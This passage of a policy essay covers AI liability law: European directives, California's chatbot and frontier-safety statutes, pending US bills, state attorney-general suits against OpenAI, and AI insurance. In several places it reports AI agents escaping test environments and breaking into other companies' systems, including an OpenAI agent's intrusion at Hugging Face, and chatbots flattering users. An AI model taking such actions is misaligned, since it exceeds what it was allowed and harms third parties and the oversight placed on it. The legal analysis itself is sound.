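In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have covered more of these harms. Victims would still have had to prove fault under national law, but judges could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

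Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that incidents involving AI agents have revived the debate over liability, including for harm done during testing. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, is among those calling for new rules. The Product Liability Directive leaves a gap for testing, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. If an agent under test in San Francisco disabled a Dutch hospital's computers, patients injured as a result probably could not use the directive against the agent's developer.

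### California's law on companion chatbots

California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The company running one must say that the chatbot is a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have and publish a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide that includes referrals to crisis services. When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep sexually explicit images from them.

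Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. Because the statute defines the duty, a family avoids much of the argument over duty of care. The family also doesn't need to show that the chatbot is a product. Recovering legal fees helps people with smaller losses, since a lawyer who would turn down a $5,000 case might take it if the company has to pay the fees. The family can also compare the company's published procedure with the transcript before discovery.

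The law requires a company to have a procedure, so a company whose reasonable procedure failed to prevent a death can argue that it complied. The extra duties toward minors apply only when the company knows the user's age, which gives it a reason not to find out. A user who didn't receive a few reminders but came to no harm probably can't sue, because the law requires an "injury in fact", the same phrase that federal courts use for standing. Families who lost someone before 2026, including the Raines, can't sue under it.

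Ryan and colleagues report that dozens of similar bills are pending or already law around the country. Such statutes may also affect cases they don't govern. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs will cite them, along with the European directive, as evidence of which risks a company could have foreseen and which safeguards were reasonable.

### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) is the closest American counterpart to the European directive, but it is only a bill. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in September 2025, and it had advanced no further by August 2026, according to PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Durbin is retiring.

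The bill would classify every AI system as a product and let injured people sue in federal court. They could allege careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or strict liability for a defect. The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer would have difficulty arguing that a harmful reply was not part of the design. But its definition of AI is so broad that it arguably covers an online tax calculator.

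To prove careless design, plaintiffs would have to show that the developer could have adopted a safer design, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Showing this usually requires an expert and some of the company's records. A jury could also infer a defect from the incident itself, if defects ordinarily cause incidents of that kind. This is close to the change Ramakrishnan wants judges to make without a statute.

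The bill has no disclosure rule like the European one. Federal judges would still apply the standing rule and the plausibility standard, although plaintiffs would have to plead fewer facts. Adding the new federal claim to a suit in state court in San Francisco would let OpenAI move the case to federal court, which many families have tried to avoid.

Its most useful part might be its ban on developers using terms and conditions that waive a user's rights, block access to a court or unreasonably limit liability. The ban would have kept the Texas family's claims against Character Technologies out of arbitration and made the alleged $100 liability limit unenforceable. A state can't easily pass the same ban, because the Supreme Court has held that federal arbitration law overrides state rules that single out arbitration clauses.

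The bill would also let a plaintiff recover from the deployer if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer could then try to get the money back from the developer. This would give businesses a reason to check whether an AI supplier is solvent before choosing it.

The bill would cover financial and reputational harm, which the European directive does not. But only individuals, groups of individuals and government lawyers could sue. K&L Gates describes a suit by the insurer Nippon Life against OpenAI to recover its costs from meritless court filings that somebody wrote with AI help. Nippon Life would have no claim under the bill, although the bill repeatedly mentions harm to businesses.

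Durbin argues in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley) that letting victims sue will make companies design for safety. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, which Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* calls a potential fairness problem. That provision might compensate more families, but it can't change how companies designed products they have already sold. The bill also wouldn't end the free-speech dispute. Its sponsors included a finding that it does not implicate expressive speech, but a judge would decide that question independently.

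Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, took much the same approach in a broader draft bill in March 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, the draft combines negligence and strict liability claims with a separate duty of care for chatbots.

### Liability to strangers

Two House proposals from late 2026 concern people harmed by AI systems they never used. One is the draft CLAIM Act, which Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in October. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

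The SAFE AI Act goes further. Its discussion draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The draft followed an outline that Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published on November 19. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

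Suppose an AI agent, told to find cheap hotel rooms, breaks into a hotel's booking system and corrupts its records. Today the hotel would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and failed to take some precaution. Under the draft, the main question would be whether the model did it without anyone intending it to. The hotel's server logs give it a better chance of proving that than of proving what the developer's engineers overlooked.

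The rule would probably not help the families in Tumbler Ridge, because a person carried out that attack. The rule's effect also depends heavily on whose intentions count. If a user had told the agent to break in, the developer could argue that the action was intended, even though a better-trained model would have refused.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. Hashim and colleagues write that most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. The Act would leave states free to adopt stronger rules.

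A Senate draft would not change what an injured person must show. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted a federal duty of care for AI companies but would have overridden state AI laws. A duty that only the government can enforce gives an injured person no new claim. If the override covered California's SB 243, Californians would lose a claim they already have.

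### Shields for developers who meet a standard

Some proposals would make it harder to sue developers. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls ordinary liability a "stick" and legal immunity a "carrot" that the law could offer in exchange for outside audits and disclosure.

The argument for immunity is that a developer would no longer have a legal reason to avoid testing its models. It could publish the flaws it found, and its customers and competitors could act on the information at once instead of waiting for a lawsuit to reveal it.

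Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil suits over errors by AI products that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use in their work. In return, developers would have to publish documents describing the model's abilities, limits and instructions. They would lose the protection if they acted recklessly.

American law already has a similar rule for prescription drugs. In most states a manufacturer has to warn the doctor, not the patient, because the doctor can judge the risk. That reasoning suits an AI product that suggests diagnoses to an experienced physician. It is weaker when the product processes thousands of scans faster than anyone could check them, and it doesn't apply to a teenager talking to a companion chatbot.

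The value of a liability shield also depends on what the developer must do to earn it. Makers of the riskiest medical devices are largely immune from state-law suits over design, but only after the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed their evidence and approved the device. Under the RISE Act, a developer would mainly have to publish documents. A developer could accurately describe a serious flaw, leave it unfixed and keep its immunity, unless a judge found that reckless.

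European governments can't offer this bargain for injuries that the Product Liability Directive covers, because national law may not limit a manufacturer's liability to the victim. A company is not liable if obeying a legal requirement caused the defect, but meeting every standard is not a complete defence. Similarly, under the AI LEAD Act, a jury could consider a developer's compliance with safety rules and still find the product defective.

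### The case for leaving the law alone

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks legislators should mostly leave AI harms to the courts. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then pass laws against it, with examples from the printing press to ChatGPT. He argues that legislators have to guess how a technology will develop, that the largest companies help write the rules, and that agencies then struggle to update them. He thinks judges can avoid these problems by applying general principles of fraud, injury and contract to each new case.

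Dickinson can cite Judge Lin's ruling in Mobley's case, which applied the word "agent" in old discrimination statutes to a software vendor. SB 243's three-hour reminder is the kind of detailed rule he expects to become outdated. His argument also counts against liability shields, since large companies would lobby for a special immunity for their industry.

But judges can develop the law only if they get to decide cases. The Garcia case settled before an appeals court could rule on it, and the Texas family's suit went to arbitration because of a federal statute that judges can't rewrite. Dickinson's objections to technology-specific laws also have little force against the Product Liability Directive, which applies the same test of reasonable safety expectations to a toaster and a chatbot.

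Dean Ball, who would shield developers in exchange for private oversight, has also tried to combine judge-made law with limited legislation. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), his draft federal bill, would require transparency about the most advanced systems and reinforce the common law as the means of holding developers accountable. It would also set a three-year "national learning period" to prevent a patchwork of precautionary AI rules. Three years is a short time to learn from the courts, since Mobley's suit against Workday has already lasted longer.

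## State attorneys general and safety regulators

States could sue OpenAI without waiting for new AI statutes because every state already has a consumer protection law. These laws forbid deceptive business practices and let the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, sue companies that break them. Florida used its law against OpenAI in June 2026. Eight more states sued on October 14, and Texas followed on October 23.

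### Why a state can sue where a customer can't

Suppose a father in Dallas pays for ChatGPT because OpenAI advertises it as safe for teenagers. He later decides that the advertisement was false, but his daughter has not been harmed. He has almost no case under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, because a consumer must show that he relied on a deceptive practice listed in the statute and was worse off as a result. But the attorney general can sue over the same advertisement whenever a suit is "in the public interest".

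In its suit against the gaming platform Roblox, Texas told the court that it "is not required to allege injuries" when it asks for civil penalties, according to Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*. Texas reads the law as not requiring that anyone saw or believed the false statement. Bracewell and Syed, whose firm defended Google against Texas, call this reading expansive. Under that reading, a state can sue before anyone has been hurt, which Tamlyn Hunt could not do in Hawaii.

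A user's arbitration agreement with a company doesn't bind the state. In 2002 the Supreme Court let the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sue Waffle House over its treatment of a worker who had signed an arbitration agreement, because the agency hadn't signed it. The Texas family whose claims against Character Technologies went to arbitration couldn't take them to a jury, but their attorney general could have sued over the same app in open court.

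The free-speech defense is weaker too, at least when a state objects to what a company says about its chatbot. The First Amendment does not protect false advertising, so the judge does not have to decide the harder question of whether the chatbot's own words are speech.

States can also avoid the information circle, in which a plaintiff needs the company's documents to win the right to see them. The Texas attorney general can demand records and sworn testimony before suing. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. According to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026), the subpoena covers the company's advertising, how it keeps users engaged, its treatment of minors and older people, and ChatGPT's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according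 to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

Civil penalties add up across violations, unlike one person's damages. Florida and Texas can each seek up to $10,000 per violation. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. If a judge counted 20,000 of them as one violation each, the maximum would be $200 million, even if no parent sued. Since most injured people never sue, these penalties could do more to deter companies than any change to the pleading rules. Companies rarely wait for a court to calculate the total. Bracewell and Syed note that Texas cases of this kind tend to settle first, as Meta did for $1.4 billion in 2024 and Google for $1.375 billion in 2025.

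### Florida's suit against OpenAI

In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state sues five OpenAI entities and their chief executive, Sam Altman, on ten counts, four of them under Florida's consumer protection law. To prove deception, the state must show a statement or omission "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances". It contrasts OpenAI's assurance that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" with evidence that the chatbot has given advice on suicide and murder. Penalties require a willful violation, which under Florida law includes conduct the company should have known was deceptive.

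OpenAI's best answer is probably that much of its marketing is puffery, the vague boasting that courts don't expect anyone to take literally. Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" fits that defense well. A promise about teenagers' safety fits it less well because it is specific enough to test. OpenAI can also cite its warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, which helped it defeat Mark Walters's defamation suit. Florida replies that the advertisements leave those warnings out.

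Another count alleges that OpenAI broke the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that generally requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. Florida brings this count under its own statute, arguing that breaking the federal law is an unfair practice. For a service that isn't aimed at children, the federal law applies only if the company has "actual knowledge" that a user is a child. Florida says OpenAI knows that children type in false birth dates. A judge may decide that this is different from knowing that a particular user is under 13.

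On the other six counts, the state faces many of the same difficulties as private plaintiffs. For negligence, it must prove a duty, a breach of that duty and proximate cause. For strict liability, it must persuade the judge that ChatGPT is a product. Public nuisance claims, which allege harm to the whole community, have had mixed results against companies that sell lawful goods. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment that the state had won against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers.

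The first ruling in any of the state suits decided which court should hear Florida's case against OpenAI. OpenAI had moved the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). A company sued by a state can't use the usual argument for moving a case to federal court, that the parties are citizens of different states, because a state is not a citizen of any state. It has to show that the case belongs there for some other reason. In September the federal court sent the suit back because relying on a breach of federal law does not turn a state consumer claim into a federal case (Mealey's, 2026, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*). The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had deceived anyone, but it should help other states that want to stay in their own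 courts.

On September 28, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state wants OpenAI to keep minors off ChatGPT, stop misrepresenting its safety, change its first-person manner of speaking, and stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The motion cites break-ins by OpenAI's AI agents, including one at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It also relies on the company's public calls for restraint: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." No ruling had emerged by early December.

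Hunt asked a federal judge for a similar order and lost for lack of standing. Florida has standing, and its courts generally presume irreparable harm when the government sues to stop a violation of law. But the state still has to connect the order to the violation. A ban on misleading parents follows from a consumer protection claim, but a ban on developing models in San Francisco doesn't, because an unreleased model hasn't deceived anyone in Florida. OpenAI can also argue that the Constitution stops one state from controlling work done in another.

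### The suits of October 2026

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states share outside lawyers and that long passages in the complaints are identical. The states mainly claim that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, and secondarily that it collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which applies consumer law to conduct fairly far from advertising.

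The states want court orders that change how ChatGPT works, along with civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that improve themselves unless it can show that they are aligned with human values. There is no agreed way to show this, so granting the request might in effect ban the work.

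Texas brought only two counts, under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a children's online safety law, the SCOPE Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). Neither requires proof that ChatGPT caused a death. The deception count is probably stronger, because a federal judge blocked parts of the SCOPE Act on free-speech grounds in 2024. The state wants $10,000 per violation and a ban on ChatGPT for Texas minors, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026). Klibanoff's *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state also wants a court-appointed evaluator to approve every new OpenAI model. That would give one Texas judge the power to license AI, which Congress has so far not given to anyone.

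OpenAI says it has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company's call for policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company". This is a reasonable objection to regulating through lawsuits, and OpenAI made a similar one when Hunt sued.

Other technology companies have defeated or delayed suits by Texas early, though on different grounds from those that work against private plaintiffs. Bracewell and Syed describe a January 2025 appeal in which Google argued successfully that Texas courts had no jurisdiction over it, because employees outside Texas had directed the statements at issue. TikTok got its case moved out of the county Texas had chosen. It also argues that people who use a free app aren't "consumers" under the Texas statute. The Texas Supreme Court had not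 ruled on that question by February 2026, and the answer matters for ChatGPT because most people use it for free.

A deeper problem with policing safety through advertising law is that a company can comply by changing either the product or the advertisement, and changing the advertisement is cheaper. Bracewell and Syed warn companies that even calling a technology "safe" can create liability. A developer that followed this advice might say less about safety. The claims over unfair practices are more useful here because OpenAI can't fix the collection of children's data by changing its advertising.

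### Politics, money and time

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and the job is a common route to higher office. Ken Paxton of Texas sued OpenAI eleven days before an election in which he was running for the US Senate. Klibanoff points out that Elon Musk was funding Paxton's campaign, and that Musk's chatbot, Grok, competes with ChatGPT. California had opened an investigation into sexual deepfakes that users made with Grok, including some of children, but Texas had taken no action against Musk. The claims against OpenAI may still be true, but these facts suggest that a developer's chance of facing a Texas suit depends on more than how dangerous its product is. A new attorney general will inherit the case in January 2027 and may have other priorities.

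Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued on October 14 are Republicans, according to Newsroom America, whereas 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from this, because a Democrat leads the 42-state investigation and it may result in more suits.

Few states have enough lawyers to fight a company of OpenAI's size for years. In an April 2026 letter, *Retention of Special Counsel*, the Iowa Attorney General's office asked for permission to hire a private firm to investigate OpenAI and recommended paying it a contingent fee, as injured people usually pay their lawyers. Florida and Texas both have the private lawyer Ashley Keller on their teams, which may be why a passage in Paxton's press release repeats Florida's complaint almost word for word. Outside firms make these suits affordable, but a firm that earns a share of the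 money has less reason to hold out for safety changes that bring in no fee.

A state can also win a penalty and fail to collect it. Mealey's (2026) reports that two states with claims against Character Technologies are among the company's creditors in bankruptcy.

### Rules that apply before harm

Every suit described so far concerns a product already in use. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about harms that have not happened yet. The laws apply only to companies building the most powerful models.

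California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and they must publish a safety report with each new model. The law defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Character Technologies would have been far too small for the main duties, and a chatbot that encouraged one teenager's suicide would not meet the definition.

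New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law in its coverage and duties. The legislature first passed a stronger version that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the bill closer to California's law.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
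| Revenue threshold for main duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Can injured people sue under it? | No, only the attorney general can seek the fine | No |

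Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and follows the same general design. It goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. In California and New York, developers mostly report on themselves.

The fines are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, or about 17 hours of sales, for the smallest company that the main duties cover. That is like a $100 ticket for a person who earns $50,000 a year. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, it is like a $1 ticket for the same person. A company that expected no worse consequence for a missing safety test would skip the test whenever running it delayed a launch by more than a day.

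The California and New York laws also don't tell a developer how safe a model has to be. A company that publishes a weak framework and follows it has complied. The case for these laws is that publishing the frameworks lets customers, investors, journalists and other governments compare them, and gives a company's own staff a written promise to hold it to. SB 53 also protects safety employees who report a serious danger to the authorities. They can sue if the company retaliates, which is the only part of the law that an individual can enforce in court.

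### Colorado's law fell before anyone could use it

Regulation can also fail early. In 2024 Colorado passed an AI Act that required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It would have covered hiring software like Workday's. The legislature postponed the start date to June 2026, and xAI challenged the law as unconstitutional before that date.

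According to Ryan and colleagues, the US Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side on April 24, 2026, and within days the parties agreed to suspend enforcement of the law. In May the legislature advanced a narrower replacement based on notices and disclosures, which would cover only automated tools that make important decisions about people.

xAI could bring this case because a company that must obey a law, or pay for breaking it, can usually show a concrete injury before the state enforces it. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2014 for an advocacy group that feared prosecution under an Ohio law. Someone who fears that an AI system will one day reject her job application has no matching right to sue its maker. Standing therefore helps developers attack safety rules early and stops the public from attacking unsafe products early. There are good reasons for letting companies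 test a law before they spend money complying with it, but the result is that a state can lose its rule before the rule has prevented anything.

The laws in California, New York and Illinois are less vulnerable to legal challenge than Colorado's was, because they mainly require disclosure and cover very few companies. But a developer could still argue that forcing it to publish its views on risk is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts.

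### What federal law adds

Congress has passed no law on the safety of the most capable models. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive companies, as it did with DoNotPay. Otherwise, much of the federal effort has gone into restraining the states. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The month before, 36 attorneys general had written to Congress to oppose a moratorium on such laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

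On September 29, 2026, developers and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Outside audits are more than California or New York requires, but the companies can abandon the commitments without breaking any federal statute.

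State consumer protection law might penalize a company that advertised its audits to the public but had quietly stopped them, because an attorney general could call the advertisement deceptive. The promise would have to reach the public in some form, since a promise made only to the White House is hard to describe as misleading customers.

Three pending proposals, among them Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would each go beyond promises by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department, setting up evaluations of advanced models and letting the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. None of the three would override stronger state laws. Unlike private plaintiffs, the regulators could look inside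 a company before anything goes wrong. But they would be under the president's control, and the current president said in November that he opposed robust regulation.

### Whether the rules give plaintiffs facts to plead

State officials have already used an AI company's admissions against it. After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, state attorneys general (2026) wrote to the company on August 4. They said "facts already in the public record" suggested it might have broken state and federal law, and they asked it to preserve its documents. By October, the eight states had included the incident in their complaints, citing OpenAI's own account of it.

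Published frameworks could also help private plaintiffs. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test whether each model can help with biological weapons, but its report on a new model shows that no such test took place. Victims of an attack planned with that model could quote both documents in their complaint. They could then allege a specific careless act without needing discovery, as the plausibility standard requires.

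SB 53 limits how often this will happen. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. Incident reports go to a state emergency office and are exempt from public records requests, and the office publishes only an anonymized annual summary. A plaintiff could ask the company for its own copy in discovery, but only after the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that reveals a greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that only broke into another company's computers might not count, so OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report the Hugging Face intrusion.

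A breach of SB 53 could still help a plaintiff in a negligence case. California courts presume negligence when a defendant breaks a statute designed to prevent the kind of injury the plaintiff suffered. That presumption might help relatives of people killed in a large AI-assisted attack, but probably not a family like the Raines, because the legislature wrote SB 53 to prevent mass casualties. Such families have more to gain from SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to publish their suicide-prevention procedures.

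Company lawyers have a reason to keep a framework's wording vague, because a precise description of a test makes it easier for a plaintiff to show that the company skipped it. Illinois's audits could counter this if the findings become public, since an outside auditor has less to lose from being specific.

If a state wins at trial, private plaintiffs may also not have to prove the same facts themselves. In 1979 the Supreme Court allowed shareholders to rely on a finding, won by federal securities regulators, that their company had issued a misleading statement. If Florida proves that OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT's safety, a family suing the company could try to rely on that finding, though state courts differ on when they allow this. A settlement, such as Meta's with the states in August, usually contains no finding that private plaintiffs could use.

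## Insurance as a check on AI developers

When someone sues a business, its liability insurance pays the damages, settlements and usually the legal bills. Insurers therefore want to prevent lawsuits, and they can act before anyone gets hurt. A fire insurer, for example, can refuse to cover a warehouse until the owner installs sprinklers. Some legal scholars hope that insurers will put similar pressure on AI developers without waiting for Congress.

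### How a premium could lead to a safer model

An insurer estimates what a developer's lawsuits will cost and charges a premium somewhat above that estimate. It may charge less if the developer runs certain safety tests, or refuse to sell the policy without them. Cyber insurers already send applicants a lengthy questionnaire about their defenses and charge less if those defenses are good, according to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*. An insurer can also exclude risks it doesn't want to cover, and inspect the company while the policy lasts. When a claim succeeds, the insurer pays up to the policy's limit, so victims can collect something even if the developer can't pay the damages itself.

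Insurance can also make a company careless because somebody else pays for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers limit it by making the company pay the first part of each loss and by rejecting claims if it broke the policy's conditions. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and would gain if more companies bought it.

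Insurers can only respond to the liability that courts impose. In the invented example, a chatbot flaw would cause $10 million of harm and cost $2 million to fix. Because most victims never sued and many suits failed, the developer could expect to pay $630,000 in damages and $300,000 in legal costs. An insurer that took over the risk would expect to pay the same $930,000 and might charge $1.1 million. Fixing the flaw would save the developer at most that premium, which is still less than the $2 million cost of the fix.

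If judges let every suit past the pleading stage, the insurer's expected costs would double and the premium would rise to about $2.2 million. The fix would then barely pay for itself, provided the insurer could check that the developer had made it.

Insurers can make up a little for weak liability law because they learn what confidential settlements cost. Nobody outside the deal knows what Character Technologies and Google paid Megan Garcia, but an insurer that had paid for several such settlements would know what they usually cost and could set other chatbot makers' premiums accordingly. Developers also have to pay premiums every year, even when their founders are sure that nothing will go wrong.

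But a liability insurer has no reason to charge a developer for harm the developer can't be held liable for. Tamlyn Hunt could not sue OpenAI over a general danger to Hawaii, so no liability insurer would ask OpenAI to reduce that danger.

*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) proposes insurance as a way to depend less on lawsuits. It would cover companies that sell AI legal advice, whose customers often can't afford to sue over a bad answer. The policy would compensate customers under predetermined rules, and the premium would depend on how well the service performed. Such rules suit legal advice because a missed filing deadline is easy to verify. It would be much harder to write a rule for deciding whether a chatbot had contributed to a suicide. A company that faces little liability also has no reason to buy such a policy unless its customers demand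 it or the law requires it.

### What ordinary business policies now leave out

Most American businesses buy commercial general liability insurance, which covers injuries, property damage and a few other claims such as libel. The standard wording comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. Until recently that wording did not mention AI, so many policies covered AI accidents that the insurer had never priced, which the industry calls silent cover. AIUC estimates that silent cover makes up more than 90 percent of insurers' AI exposure, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Some people in the industry think such warnings are exaggerated and help to sell new policies.

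In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from coverage under these policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) includes Verisk's description of them.

| Form | Claims it excludes when they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel |
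| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Suppose a hardware store's chatbot tells a customer to mix bleach with an ammonia cleaner, and the customer ends up in hospital. If the store's policy includes CG 40 47, the store, rather than its insurer, has to pay the customer.

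*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that more than 60 insurers have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI, and that regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests. W.R. Berkley's exclusion is especially broad. It bars coverage for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose coverage even if the plaintiff wrongly blames AI. ISO confirmed in July that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

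These requests don't show how many businesses have lost cover. AIG, for instance, said it had no current plans to use the permission it sought. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. No court had yet interpreted the forms in a leading case.

Allen also reproduces a table by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, that marks about 80 percent of the combinations of AI risk and policy type as excluded. That figure overstates the gap in coverage because, for example, a discrimination claim over hiring software counts as covered under employment insurance but as excluded under policies that were never meant for such claims. Allen's paper, which recommends licensed private auditors for AI as part of the solution, received funding from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes them.

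The exclusions have mixed effects on safety. A large retailer without cover has more reason to test its chatbot, because it will pay for every injury itself. A small store may drop the chatbot, or it may go bankrupt after one bad accident and leave the injured customer with nothing. The company that built the underlying model is little affected in either case.

A few specialists sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover that pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer for errors and made-up answers, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that insurers were concentrating on different types of AI risk, some on declining accuracy and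 others on copyright or deepfakes. The study relied on public descriptions, which can overstate what the contracts cover.

### Cover for the companies that build the models

The largest developers can't buy enough insurance to cover their biggest claims. OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report that Allen cites. That is a fifth of Anthropic's settlement with authors. In the prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic discloses that its insurance did not cover the full settlement and warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

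The $300 million may go further in injury suits. If each of the 33 ChatGPT cases in San Francisco ended like the first social media trial, with $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, compensation would total $99 million and punitive damages another $99 million. California does not let insurers pay punitive damages, so OpenAI would have to pay those itself.

Insurers may also refuse to defend such suits. Allen reports that a Delaware judge ruled in February 2026 that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over addictive design. Liability policies generally cover accidents, and insurers can argue that a company's design choices are not accidents. If courts apply that reasoning to chatbots, developers will have to pay claims over their design choices themselves. This avoids moral hazard, but it also gives insurers no reason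 to check the design.

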